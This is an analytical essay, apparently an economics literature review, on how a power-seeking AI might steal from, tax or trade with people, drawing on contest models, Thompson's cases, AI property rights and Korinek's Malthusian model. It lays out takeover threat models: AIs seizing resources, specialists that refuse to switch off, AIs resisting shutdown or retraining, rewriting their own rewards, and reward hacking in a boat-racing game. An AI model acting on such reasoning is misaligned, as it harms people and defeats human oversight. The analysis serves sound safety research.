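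Others have made much the same argument without the mathematics. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* applies it to any major improvement, arguing that an AI about as intelligent as a person would see that its improved version might not share its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches a similar conclusion but criticises Gans for relying on the debatable assumptions that self-improvement requires narrow specialists and that an AI cannot solve the control problem.

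If Gans is right, AIs will get all their resources through voluntary trade. His conclusion that a paperclip AI cannot make people worse off is too strong, because an AI that only trades can still outbid them for resources.

### Goals as incomplete contracts

The paperclip AI would have nothing to fear from a specialist that shared its goal, but economists have a theory of why it is difficult to write that goal into the specialist. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, with an employment contract. A complete contract would align worker and employer perfectly by specifying what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall well short of this. An order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane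 destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded an AI for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, the AI went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to AI. Nobody can foresee every situation, and providing for the foreseeable ones takes effort. Parties leave out terms that a court could not verify, much as designers have to leave out goals they don't know how to teach. People also leave gaps deliberately when they expect to learn more and renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that researchers should look for the best imperfect reward.

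They also note that a worker comes to the job with their own interests, while an AI's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the AI and its designer should have the same goal. But once the AI is running with an unintended goal, each side can gain at the other's expense, and a sufficiently capable AI may try to manipulate people or rewrite its own reward.

Incomplete contracts between people work reasonably well because courts, customs and the threat of losing future business fill the gaps. None of these exist in the jungle model, where the strong take resources from the weak. A paperclip AI could not renegotiate with a specialist that had become stronger than it, so it would have to get the specialist's goal right the first time. This supports Gans's view that an AI would face a control problem of its own.

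A paperclip AI's goal is easier to write down than people's goals are. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies contract theory to language models and identifies two obstacles to a complete reward function. Real applications involve too many situations to list, and human values are hard to translate into rewards. The second obstacle hardly matters for an AI that wants only paperclips. One critic of Gans similarly argued that an AI already has code describing its goal and could copy it. Another commenter replied that this code might not be in a separate module that the AI can extract and reuse. The reply seems right about systems that learn their goals in training, but less so about the paperclip program in the thought experiment.

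An AI that copies its goal into a more capable AI can also end up competing with it. Salib imagines an AI that gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself. If it copies this goal, the new AI will want credit for its own paperclips, and the two will compete for steel. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, would avoid this particular problem.

Gans considers a different solution, in which the paperclip AI tells the specialist to gather resources and hand them over. Once it has done so, the specialist has no further reason to exist and should switch itself off. But switching off is irreversible, and the specialist can't be certain that nobody will need it again or that it has enough power, so it stays on and keeps accumulating power. The specialist is now stronger than the paperclip AI and uses resources that the paperclip AI would rather turn into paperclips.

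This argument shows that the specialist would keep too much, but not that it would keep everything. Suppose it seizes 100 units, spends 40 on strength and holds back another 10 in case it needs them later. The paperclip AI still receives 50 units, ten times what it had before. Proposition 3 requires the specialist to leave the paperclip AI with less than it started with, and a cautious specialist that does want to hand over resources might not do that.

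### Whether the AI has to be certain

Gans writes in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, a blog post introducing the argument, that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control. But an AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips will take a risk if the prize is large enough. Let q be the probability that the specialist hands over the 60 units left after the 40y² takeover, and suppose the paperclip AI otherwise loses everything. If each unit makes the same number of paperclips, the gamble is worth taking when 60q is more than 5, or when q is above about 8%. If the specialist could win 6,000 units instead, any chance above one in 1,200 would be enough.

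Diminishing returns make an AI more cautious. If the value it achieves is the square root of the resources it uses, it will gamble only if q is above 29% for the prize of 60 units, or about 3% for the prize of 6,000. An AI that can finish its task with the 5 units it has, and is satisfied that it has done so, will not gamble at all. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for AIs with modest goals, which have the least reason to take over, and weakest for the open-ended maximiser he set out to study.

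*Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* similarly argues that the benefit of extra power might outweigh the risk, even for an AI without a very good chance of preserving all its goals. (FOOM is slang for a very rapid increase in AI capabilities.) A critic of Gans added that people have better reasons to hold back than a paperclip AI does. People have roughly similar values, so someone unsure whether they have solved the control problem can ask for help or wait for someone else to solve it. A paperclip AI has no reason to expect anyone else to build an AI with the same goal.

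However, the paperclip AI could wait until its own research showed how to control a power specialist. Proposition 3 allows it to switch on research specialists, and it could have one study the problem. Salib similarly argues that AIs of roughly human ability would see the danger in more capable successors and would prefer to pause until they knew how to align them. If so, self-regulation would be temporary. The delay could still be valuable because people could use it to work on the same problem, but they would be relying on the AI not to solve it first.

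The argument also assumes that the AI making the decision understands the danger. If 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a stronger successor, the remaining one may build it because it doesn't care whether the successor shares its goals. Salib replies that AIs might find it easier than people do to cooperate in preventing this, and cites recent work in algorithmic game theory. People can also build power-seeking AIs themselves, which Gans calls the greater risk in his 2018 column. His later *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* concludes that even funders who put safety ahead of profit could not minimise the harm from unrestricted products that for-profit firms might release.

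### An AI that improves without a successor

Gans's other objection to his own argument is that an AI might become more powerful without creating a separate AI. If it can learn to take resources while keeping its original goal, it has no control problem, and Proposition 2 applies again. Gans leaves open whether this is possible and presents it as the question researchers should concentrate on.

His case for specialists seems too weak to settle the matter, because the division of labour explains why a specialist would gain power faster or more cheaply, but the proposition requires a specialist to be the only way to gain it. Suppose that a specialist can gain strength at a cost of 40y², while the paperclip AI can do it alone at 60y². Working alone, the AI still seizes 83 units, keeps about 42 after costs, and does not have to trust anyone. People would be only 17 units better off than under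 the specialist. An AI might also become stronger without changing its program, for instance by buying more computers or paying people to help it.

Salib argues that an AI modifying its own code would face much the same alignment difficulties as one building a new system. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) provides some theoretical support. It finds that an agent that optimises imperfectly can drift from its original goal at an exponential rate as it modifies itself, whereas incomplete knowledge alone does not have this effect. As an illustration, if each revision preserved 90% of the match with the original goal, about 35% would remain after ten revisions and 12% after twenty.

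This kind of drift deters an AI from improving itself only if the AI notices the problem beforehand. Salib's argument therefore depends heavily on the order in which AIs learn to improve themselves, recognise the danger of misaligned successors, and align those successors. An AI that can improve itself before it can recognise the danger will go ahead and improve itself, while one that recognises the danger first will wait until it knows how to align its successors. Salib considers the safer orders much more likely, since recognising the risk seems to take only roughly human intelligence, while solving alignment is hard even for people.

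*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that formal models have established conditions under which idealised agents preserve their goals. It remains unclear whether systems based on language models would also preserve their goals while repeatedly revising the way they improve themselves. A revision can change the standard by which the system chooses its next revision, so a guarantee for one version does not automatically cover the next.

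### Coalitions and resistance

Both the danger in Proposition 2 and the safeguard in Proposition 3 depend on how power works in the jungle, where each agent acts alone. Agents are only ranked by strength, so the strengths of several people can't be added together. If they could, people with strengths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would have a combined strength of 1.5, and an AI that had used 40 units to reach a strength of 1 could not rob them. Weak agents could then protect themselves by joining together, although AIs could form coalitions too. Piccione and Rubinstein planned to add coalitions to the model and warned that their stability was "a subtle issue".

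Power may also not follow a single ranking. Richter and Rubinstein describe three fighters who differ in agility, speed and strength, where one beats another by being better at two of the three. Each can beat one rival and lose to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors. If all three want the same house, no allocation is stable, because someone can always throw out whoever lives there. An AI could be in a similar position if it were better than people at persuasion and hacking, while people controlled its electricity supply.

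Nobody fights in the jungle model because, Rubinstein argues, a weaker agent who is certain to lose will hand over the goods without resisting. That is reasonable when everyone knows who would win. Richter and Rubinstein suggest that a model could instead give each side a probability of winning. Gans could also have let people spend resources on defence. If fights are uncertain and destructive, an AI may prefer to bargain.

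Fighting costs would make people safer from an AI, but they would also make the AI safer from its own specialists. Suppose the power specialist would lose 6 units by attacking the paperclip AI, which has only 5 units to take. The specialist would do better not to attack. The paperclip AI could then switch the specialist on without risking what it has, and even a small chance of receiving a share of the proceeds would make doing so worthwhile.

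## Choosing between trade, taxation and theft

Nobody fights in the jungle model, because everyone knows who would win. When the outcome is uncertain, each side has a reason to use up resources to improve its chances. The amount they use up affects whether an AI does better by stealing from people, taxing them or paying them.

### The cost of a fight

Economists often describe such a fight with a form of contest model that goes back to Gordon Tullock. Suppose an AI and a group of people fight over a prize worth V. The AI spends a, people spend h, and each unit the AI spends counts m times as much as a unit people spend. The AI's chance of winning is ma/(ma + h), and neither side gets its spending back.

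Each side spends more until one extra unit adds one unit to its expected winnings. For the AI this means Vmh/(ma + h)² = 1, and for people it means Vma/(ma + h)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if a = h, so each side spends Vm/(1 + m)².

If the prize is 100 and the sides are equally effective (m = 1), each spends 25. The fight wastes half the prize, and each side nets 25 on average. If the AI is nine times as effective (m = 9), each side spends 9. The AI wins nine times out of ten, so it nets 81 on average, while people net 1. The waste is only 18, because people would gain little by spending more and the AI doesn't need to. At m = 99, the waste falls to about 2.

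A bargain could save the resources that fighting would waste. With m = 9, any peaceful split that gives the AI between 81 and 99 leaves both sides better off. If they share the savings equally, people get 10 instead of 1. People still get very little because the AI would not accept less than the 81 it could win by fighting.

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a war between people and AIs that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so avoiding war leaves 20% to bargain over.

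### Bargains that nobody can enforce

If a bargain always wastes less than a fight, it is not obvious why anyone fights. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard answer in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which emphasises hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce.

Hidden information matters because each side may overrate its chances. If people and the AI each believe they have the ninefold advantage, each will demand at least 81 of the 100, and no split can satisfy both.

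Promises become hard to trust when power is shifting. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched this year, but the AI will be nine times as effective next year. People can expect 25 out of 100 if they fight now. If they wait, the AI could get 81 by fighting, so it will never leave them more than 19. So they do better by fighting now, even though both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI grows stronger in peace and then hands over 40. Once it is strong, the AI would have 60 if it kept that promise and 81 if it broke it, so people have no reason to believe it. Handing over part of the 40 this year would help only if people could use it up, or put it out of the AI's reach, before the balance changes.

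A court that could enforce the promise would solve the problem. But Salib and Goldstein point out that no court could enforce an agreement not to fight, because an AI that broke it and won would have defeated the court too.

### Theft that people can punish

Thompson looks for situations in which an AI that gives no weight to human welfare would still leave people something out of self-interest. He considers four, starting with one in which people can still punish the AI.

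Suppose some zinc is worth 100 to the AI and costs 60 to buy. The AI gains 40 by buying it and 100 by stealing it, but it loses 50 if people punish the theft. People lose 60 if they do nothing about the theft. If it costs them 30 to recover the zinc and punish the AI, they will do so, and an AI that expects this will buy the zinc. If it costs them 80, they will not, and the AI will steal the zinc.

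A harsher punishment makes no difference when the threat to impose it isn't credible. For example, a threat to cut off the AI's electricity won't deter it if the blackout would hurt people more than the theft did. Thompson's list of possible sanctions includes taking a bond that the AI has posted for good behaviour, which seems especially useful because the bond can offset the cost of enforcement. If people can keep a bond of 30, a punishment that would have cost them 80 costs only 50, which can make the threat credible.

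An AI could exploit this logic by stealing in amounts too small to be worth punishing. Thompson accepts that people may put up with some harm, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would cost too much. But his game is played only once. People who expect repeated thefts have a reason to punish even a minor one to deter later ones, even when doing so leaves them worse off in the short run.

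### Moving to another AI's territory

In Thompson's second case, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. He credits the logic to the economist Charles Tiebout, who described in 1956 how residents choose between local governments by moving.

A patient AI takes little enough that people stay, because it then gets a moderate amount in every period. If it took everything, it would get a large amount once, but people would then permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's area.

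The threat to leave works only if people would lose less under a rival AI. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. A patient rival would also have its own reason to skim from newcomers, but moving doesn't help if all the AIs are impatient or if they collude.

Moving protects skills and portable equipment much better than it protects land, mines or power lines, which are among the things an AI is most likely to want. Century Aluminum could choose Oklahoma for its next smelter, but it could not move the grid connection at Hawesville, Kentucky.

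### A ruler that expects to stay

The third case removes the rivals. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a secure autocrat has reason to limit what it takes from its subjects. Such a ruler has an "encompassing interest", or a stake in its subjects' future output, because it can tax that output year after year. If it takes everything now, people will have less reason or ability to produce later.

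How much an AI that taxes people leaves them depends on how they respond to the tax. Suppose people would make 160 units per period without a tax, and a tax rate of t cuts this to 160(1 − t). The AI's revenue is 160t(1 − t), which is highest at a rate of 50%. People then make 80 units, hand over 40 and keep 40, a quarter of what they would have had without the AI.

Whether the AI prefers this to theft depends on how patient it is, as measured by its discount factor δ. Let T be its revenue per period from taxation. Let S be what it gets in the first period by stealing everything, and s what it gets in each later period from the little that people still make. Taxation for ever is worth

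T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ),

and theft is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxation is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, or

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up today by not stealing, and the denominator is how far its income falls after a theft. If theft yields 100 once and 10 per period afterwards, while taxation yields 40 per period, the AI taxes when the discount factor δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. When δ is 0.5, theft is worth 110 and taxation 80. When δ is 0.8, theft is worth 140 and taxation 200. The same condition applies when an AI with rivals chooses between skimming and stealing, with T as the amount it skims.

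Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily. It can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But a long life doesn't by itself make an agent patient in the sense the model requires. If an AI can double its resources every year by investing them, it will value next year's tax revenue at half as much as the same revenue today, even if it doesn't care when it gets its paperclips. Its effective discount factor is 0.5, so it steals. An AI that has a 40% chance in each period of losing power to a rival or a newer model also has an effective discount factor of at most 0.6.

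The length of a period also matters. If taxation yields 40 a year, a discount factor of 0.67 corresponds to an interest rate of 50% a year, and most agents would be patient enough to wait for it. If people take ten years to produce that 40, the same discount factor corresponds to only about 4% a year. An AI that thinks and builds much faster than people may find their output too slow to wait for.

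Even when the condition holds, people are guaranteed very little. Thompson argues that an AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract in the long run. This would protect people who produce more than their upkeep requires, but not those too old or ill to work. He also suggests that the AI might gain by committing itself to a fixed tax, as some human rulers did, because people work and invest more when they expect to keep the proceeds. However, those rulers often faced parliaments with some power to hold them to their word, whereas nobody in this case has such power over the AI.

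### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth case, an AI gets only one chance to take from people, so it has no stake in what they produce later. He adapts this case from Peter Leeson's 2007 work on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People who accumulated goods attracted raids, so they had reason to keep little in stock and produce more only after receiving payment.

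The same strategy might work against an AI. If people produce a large surplus of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for their own needs, there is almost nothing to steal, so the AI must choose between ignoring them and paying in advance for zinc that doesn't yet exist. Suppose that receiving the zinc later is worth 40 to the AI, after payment, and that using its time elsewhere is worth 30. The AI pays in advance if a payoff at delivery is worth at least 75% as much to it as the same payoff today. Otherwise it ignores the people, who remain poor but are not harmed.

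Thompson says that people do worse in each case than in the one before. But by his own payoffs, people who sell on credit get the full value of trade, so they do better than people who pay taxes to a monopolist and get nothing in return.

The arrangement also depends on the model's assumption that people gain the same amount from the advance whether or not they do the work. Under that assumption, the threat of even a small later theft is enough to make them deliver. If the work instead cost them 20 and the AI could recover only 5 from a defaulter, they would keep the advance and do nothing, and an AI that foresaw this would not pay it. The AI could threaten them with something worse than theft, but then it could use the same threat to make them work without pay, and the model doesn't allow for such threats.

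Withholding future output doesn't protect resources that already exist. If people stop refining zinc, an AI can't steal the metal they would have made, but it can still seize the ore, the land above it and nearby power stations.

### An AI that does not need people

In the third and fourth cases, the AI holds back only because it needs human output. Thompson justifies this need by comparative advantage (discussed in the section on wages) and assumes that the AI's income after a theft is whatever impoverished people still produce. But an AI that had seized mines, land and power stations could run them itself.

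The model is easy to extend to cover this. The 100 from theft and the 40 per period from taxation stay the same, but the later income of 10 is replaced by s, the AI's own output from the seized resources. The AI then prefers taxation only if its discount factor is at least 60/(100 − s).

| AI's own output per period after the theft | Discount factor needed for taxation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
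| 30 | 0.86 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | None is high enough |

At 40, the AI earns as much per period without people as it would by taxing them, and it also gets the extra 60 at the start, so no degree of patience protects people. Above 40, patience strengthens the AI's incentive to get rid of people, because a patient AI puts more weight on the higher income it will earn afterwards.

The credit arrangement fails in a similar way. If the AI gains as much from using its time elsewhere as from trading, it will not pay in advance, however patient it is. Keeping only small stocks of zinc will not protect people if the AI wants the land they live on.

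Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires enforcement, exit and patience to fail at once. The extension suggests that human usefulness belongs on this list too, and that patience offers no protection without it. Thompson also argues that a self-sufficient AI with no interest in what people own would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit pollution or other side effects. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI wants nothing they have. An AI that wants people's resources but has no use for the people themselves is more worrying.

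Human rulers might come to think about their subjects in the same way. An argument known as the intelligence curse starts from countries that live on oil revenue. Their governments don't depend on taxing people, so they have less reason to educate them or keep them healthy. If AI produces most of what a government or company wants, its leaders will have less reason to invest in people, even in countries without oil.

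Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a severe version, which he treats as unlikely but catastrophic. In his account, elites have always depended on other people for production and military strength. Capable AI and robots would end that dependence, giving elites an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income for displaced workers. He also expects people to invest less in learning skills if they must compete with AI. In the terms of the model, tax revenue from people would fall while the income available without them rose. If tax revenue fell from 40 to 30 and the income available without people rose from 10 to 30, patience would stop protecting people well before AI matched what they used to produce.

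Not all oil-rich governments neglect their people, though. Norway had a well-functioning democracy before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely. Voters who can remove a government are in much the same position as the people in Thompson's first case, who don't have to be profitable because they can impose a credible sanction. If Carvalho is right that military power will also stop depending on the population, people would need to secure that kind of control before they lose their economic usefulness.

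### Property rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. Their reason is human safety rather than the welfare of AIs. The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which could either win or lose a fight with people.

Under current law an AI is its owner's property. If its goals turn out to differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to prevent this. The owner gets most of the benefit of shutting it down, while everyone else shares the danger if the AI fights back. Legal penalties add no further deterrent, since the AI already expects to lose everything.

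Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

A simple ban on deleting AIs might not prevent mutual attack. It would if it guaranteed an AI 1,500 for working obediently and left people with 3,500, because the AI would get only 1,000 from mutual attack and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave people with 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, and an AI that people leave alone does better to attack. An AI would also have reason to expect people to withdraw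 such a right later, since every improvement in its treatment comes at their expense.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In the model, each ordinary exchange, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine, is worth 3 to each side, and a court can enforce it because the stakes are small. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack, which would end the trade.

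This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. That is true only for very patient agents. If δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000. Hardly any agent would be patient enough if exchanges happened once a year, but with daily exchanges a discount factor of about 0.8 a year would be enough. Their proposal therefore needs a large and busy market between people and AIs, which they expect to involve billions of contracts.

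Even then, each side has to trust the other. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run. If people attack, an AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. It should trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that people will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help by signaling that people intend to trade.

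They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence comes from groups that could remain useful to each other. Carvalho thinks the fate of indigenous societies under colonialism is the closest precedent for his catastrophic scenario, in which people face a far more capable economy that no longer needs them.

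The argument for rights, like Thompson's, depends on humans being useful. Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans and AIs traded only resources, peace would last only until those resources had changed hands, and that an AI short of energy might prefer to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". Their peaceful outcome also requires that neither side knows when trade will end. If both could foresee the last worthwhile exchange, each would plan to attack then, which would give each a reason to attack slightly before the other.

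*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computers they need to exist. It also asks why a superintelligence would remain loyal once it had these rights, and answers in part that AIs would want the law to protect them from each other. That is a good reason for AIs to want courts, but AIs that respected one another's property could still agree to ignore everyone else's.

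### If AIs lawfully acquire most of the wealth

An AI that can own property can also grow rich. Suppose that AIs begin with 1% of all wealth and increase it by 20% a year, while people increase theirs by 5%. After about 34 years, the AIs would own half of all wealth without having broken any contracts. People would be more than five times as rich as at the start, but this may not help them much if they need land or energy that richer AIs also want.

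Salib and Goldstein worry mainly that AIs could use their wealth to buy weapons, political influence or greater intelligence. A moderately powerful AI might keep the peace only until it could win easily, and people would then face a far more dangerous opponent than in an early fight. They answer that in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks almost at once, so rights can only prevent or postpone the conflict. That result follows from treating the starting point as a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. If people could have kept such an AI under control without giving it rights, letting it grow rich would add to the danger.

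They would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, and require them to report how they use their computing power. They also oppose giving AIs comprehensive privacy rights, partly because hidden capabilities make it harder for each side to judge who would win a war. Once AIs have property, fines and trading bans can deter them from breaking these rules. But people have to be able to impose the penalties, as in Thompson's first case, and that becomes harder as the AIs grow richer.

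Great wealth might also make an AI more peaceful. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and the AI would have a 90% chance of winning. Fighting would leave the AI with 72% of the original total on average and people with 8%, so neither side gains by fighting while the AI owns between 72% and 92%. If it owns less, it does better to attack. If it owns more, people would gain on average by trying to take some of its wealth back, perhaps by voting for confiscation before anyone resorts to force. On these numbers, a law that kept most wealth in human hands would give a strong AI a reason to attack.

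## Humans and machines sharing a fixed supply of land or energy

In *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?* (Newman, 2018), Korinek says that even AI systems that respect human life are likely to use a lot of land and energy, which would raise prices and impoverish people. He presented a model of this competition in several talks in 2018 and 2019. His CV (Korinek, 2024) still lists the paper on the model as a working paper. His slides state the main results without proofs, but a small numerical example is enough to check most of them.

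### People and machines in the same terms

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) describes machines and people in the same way, rather than treating machines as capital that people own. Each absorbs resources and supplies labour, and its numbers depend on how much it absorbs. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, but the economic function is the same.

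Korinek describes how a population changes with a growth function, G. If each unit of a population absorbs x this period, the population will be G(x) times as large next period. The subsistence requirement is the amount per unit that keeps the population constant. With the simplest growth function, G(x) = x, a population that absorbs 1 per unit stays the same size, and one that absorbs 1.1 grows by 10%. He measures both populations by the work they can do, so a computer that becomes twice as fast counts as two.

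Economists normally start from what each agent wants. Korinek says we can describe the same behaviour either as maximising a utility function, which scores how much an agent likes each outcome, or as maximising the growth function. Suppose a machine has a budget of 12, chips cost 2, energy costs 1, and its growth depends on chips multiplied by energy. It grows fastest with 3 chips and 6 units of energy, for a product of 18. A machine that liked having chips and energy, and ranked every combination in the same order as growth does, would buy the same things, so an observer could not tell the two machines apart by their purchases.

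In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) cites Malthus and Omohundro for this equivalence. Malthus argued in 1798 that people multiply whenever they have enough to live on, until food runs short again. Korinek remarks that the drives Omohundro described look a lot like the behavior of living beings. But the two descriptions match only while the agent values nothing that competes with growth. The match fails for parents who have two children instead of three so that they can pay for their education, and for a machine that makes paperclips from steel it could have used to grow.

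### How many of each the land can support

Suppose there is one unit of land, or of some other fixed factor such as energy. Korinek's dynamic Malthusian frontier consists of the largest combinations of people and machines that it can support indefinitely. At each point on the frontier, output exactly covers the subsistence requirements of both populations, and one population can be larger only if the other is smaller.

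Let Lh be the number of people, Lm the number of machines, and output

Y = √(Lh + 4Lm).

A machine does the work of four people. The square root reflects crowding on the land, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. People and machines each have a subsistence requirement of 1. In a competitive market, workers of both kinds earn their marginal product, which adds up to half of output, and the landowner gets the other half as rent.

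Without machines, the land supports 1 unit of people (a unit could be a billion). They produce 1 unit of output, half of which goes to wages and half to rent. A machine does four times the work of a person, whose marginal product is 0.5, so the first small addition of machines raises output by 2 per machine. Each machine uses up 1 unit of output, which leaves 1 to support more people. This surplus shrinks as machines are added and reaches zero when total output is 2. The land then supports 4/3 units of people and 2/3 units of machines.

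In Korinek's more general example, output is T^α(AhLh + AmLm)^(1−α). T is the quantity of land, α is the share of output that goes to its owner, Ah and Am are the productivity of a person and a machine, and sh and sm are their subsistence requirements. Machines raise the largest sustainable human population if

(1 − α)Am/sm > Ah/sh.

With the numbers above, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. A machine that did the work of only 1.5 people would add 0.75 to output and absorb 1, so keeping it would mean fewer people. In this example, machines have to be more than twice as productive as people, relative to what they absorb, because land's share of output is half. If that share were 80%, they would have to be more than five times as productive.

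### What ownership decides

At the human maximum of 4/3 people, the human wage is only 0.25, half what it was without machines. People survive because they own the land. Together they earn 1/3 in wages and 1 in rent, which just covers their needs. Each machine earns 1, all of which goes to its upkeep. Korinek writes that this outcome could mean either that people own the machines along with everything else or that the machines are "emancipated but broke".

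If machines own the land instead and production works as before, they multiply until there are 4 of them, which together produce 4 units of output and consume all of it. Half of each machine's income is its wage and half is rent. A person looking for work would earn 0.125, an eighth of what a person needs, so no people survive.

Shared ownership leads to outcomes between these two. The table extends Korinek's example to some of them, with rounded figures.

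| Share of land that people own | People | Machines | Output | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 56% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.52 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 0.14 |
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.13 |

People need to own about 56% of the land for their population to be as large as it was before the machines were introduced. If they own less, their population is smaller, even though the economy is much larger.

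The populations can diverge quickly. Suppose 0.1 units of machines arrive on land where 1 unit of people lives, and both populations follow G(x) = x. Output rises to about 1.18. If people own the land, they receive 1.01 per unit and their population grows by about 1% in one period, while the machines earn 1.69 per unit and grow by 69%. If the machines own the land, people receive only their wage of 0.42, and their population falls by 58%.

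### An economy without people

Korinek argues that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible, even if the machines aren't conscious. In an economy of 4 machines and no people, each machine buys the energy and parts it needs with the income from its labour and land, so demand equals output. He calls it a fallacy to think that such an economy couldn't work because nobody would be left to buy anything.

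Korinek has tried to measure how much output already goes to machines. In US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, he counted household consumption, 68% of GDP, as absorbed by humans and investment, 18%, as absorbed by machines. He divided government spending between the two. He thinks 18% is far too low, because firms record most of what machines absorb as an ordinary business expense. But investment also includes new houses, which people live in, and much of the rest goes into equipment that makes things for people, so the division doesn't show much about whom the economy serves.

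Korinek also sees large technology companies as an early form of artificial agent, because they absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves and accumulate wealth while their shareholders have limited control. The Darden School of Business reports that technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, and that Korinek estimated the economy of artificial agents had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy almost stagnated. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Korinek (2026) still describes governments, corporations and markets as artificial entities that have developed "interests of their own".

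The comparison helps explain control, since a company can pursue growth that few of its owners or employees would have chosen. It works less well for ownership, because a company's wealth belongs to its shareholders, who can sell their shares or, with enough votes, replace the board. In the model's terms, most companies are on land that people own.

Korinek lists other signs that would fit the rise of artificial agents, including a falling labour share of income, larger corporate savings in information technology, and higher prices for programmers and for land in Silicon Valley. Each could have other causes, such as monopoly power or restrictions on housebuilding. Unlike land, programmers' skills stay scarce only until machines can write the code.

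### The long run

Korinek then lets machine productivity grow without limit, while human productivity does not keep pace. He concludes that, in the long run, the marginal product of human labour and the number of people both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property rights and stay at the human maximum, none of the fixed factors used to make human goods is of value to machines, or human labour remains essential for something that machines cannot do without.

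In the numerical example, human ownership of land keeps the population from shrinking, but wages still fall. If a machine does the work of 100 people instead of 4, the land people own can support a population of about 25 units, compared with 1 before there were machines. Their wage is 0.01, and nearly all their income is rent.

People don't need to own all the land for this to work. If they permanently keep a tenth of it, the human population is 0.22 units when machines are 4 times as productive as people, and 4.8 units when machines are 100 times as productive. Keeping that tenth also prevents the population from falling below 0.1 units, because people could always stop dealing with the machines and farm the land themselves. The population can fall to zero only if people keep losing land.

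People might lose their land in several ways. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, mentions that machines may be more productive or more patient than people, may use superior intelligence to extract income, and may use force. Patience alone could be enough. A plot that yields a rent of 1 a year forever is worth 20 to a person who discounts the future at 5% a year and 50 to an AI that discounts it at 2%. Both gain if the AI buys it for 35. If the seller spends the money instead of investing it, the seller's children will have to live on their wages.

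The model also treats people as a single owner, although land ownership is very unequal. In the example without machines, the population of landless workers living on wages alone would be only 0.25. Machines would then lower their wage from 1 to 0.25, and without support these workers would die out, even though people still owned all the land.

The exception for separate inputs looks weak for land and energy. Machines have little use for wheat, but they could use wheat fields for solar panels, and people need energy to grow, transport and cook food. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* mentions the role of biofuels in recent famines, where fuel competed with food. It also notes that people are made of common elements that circulate in nature, while most current machines use materials that are running out, which could make intelligent devices expensive.

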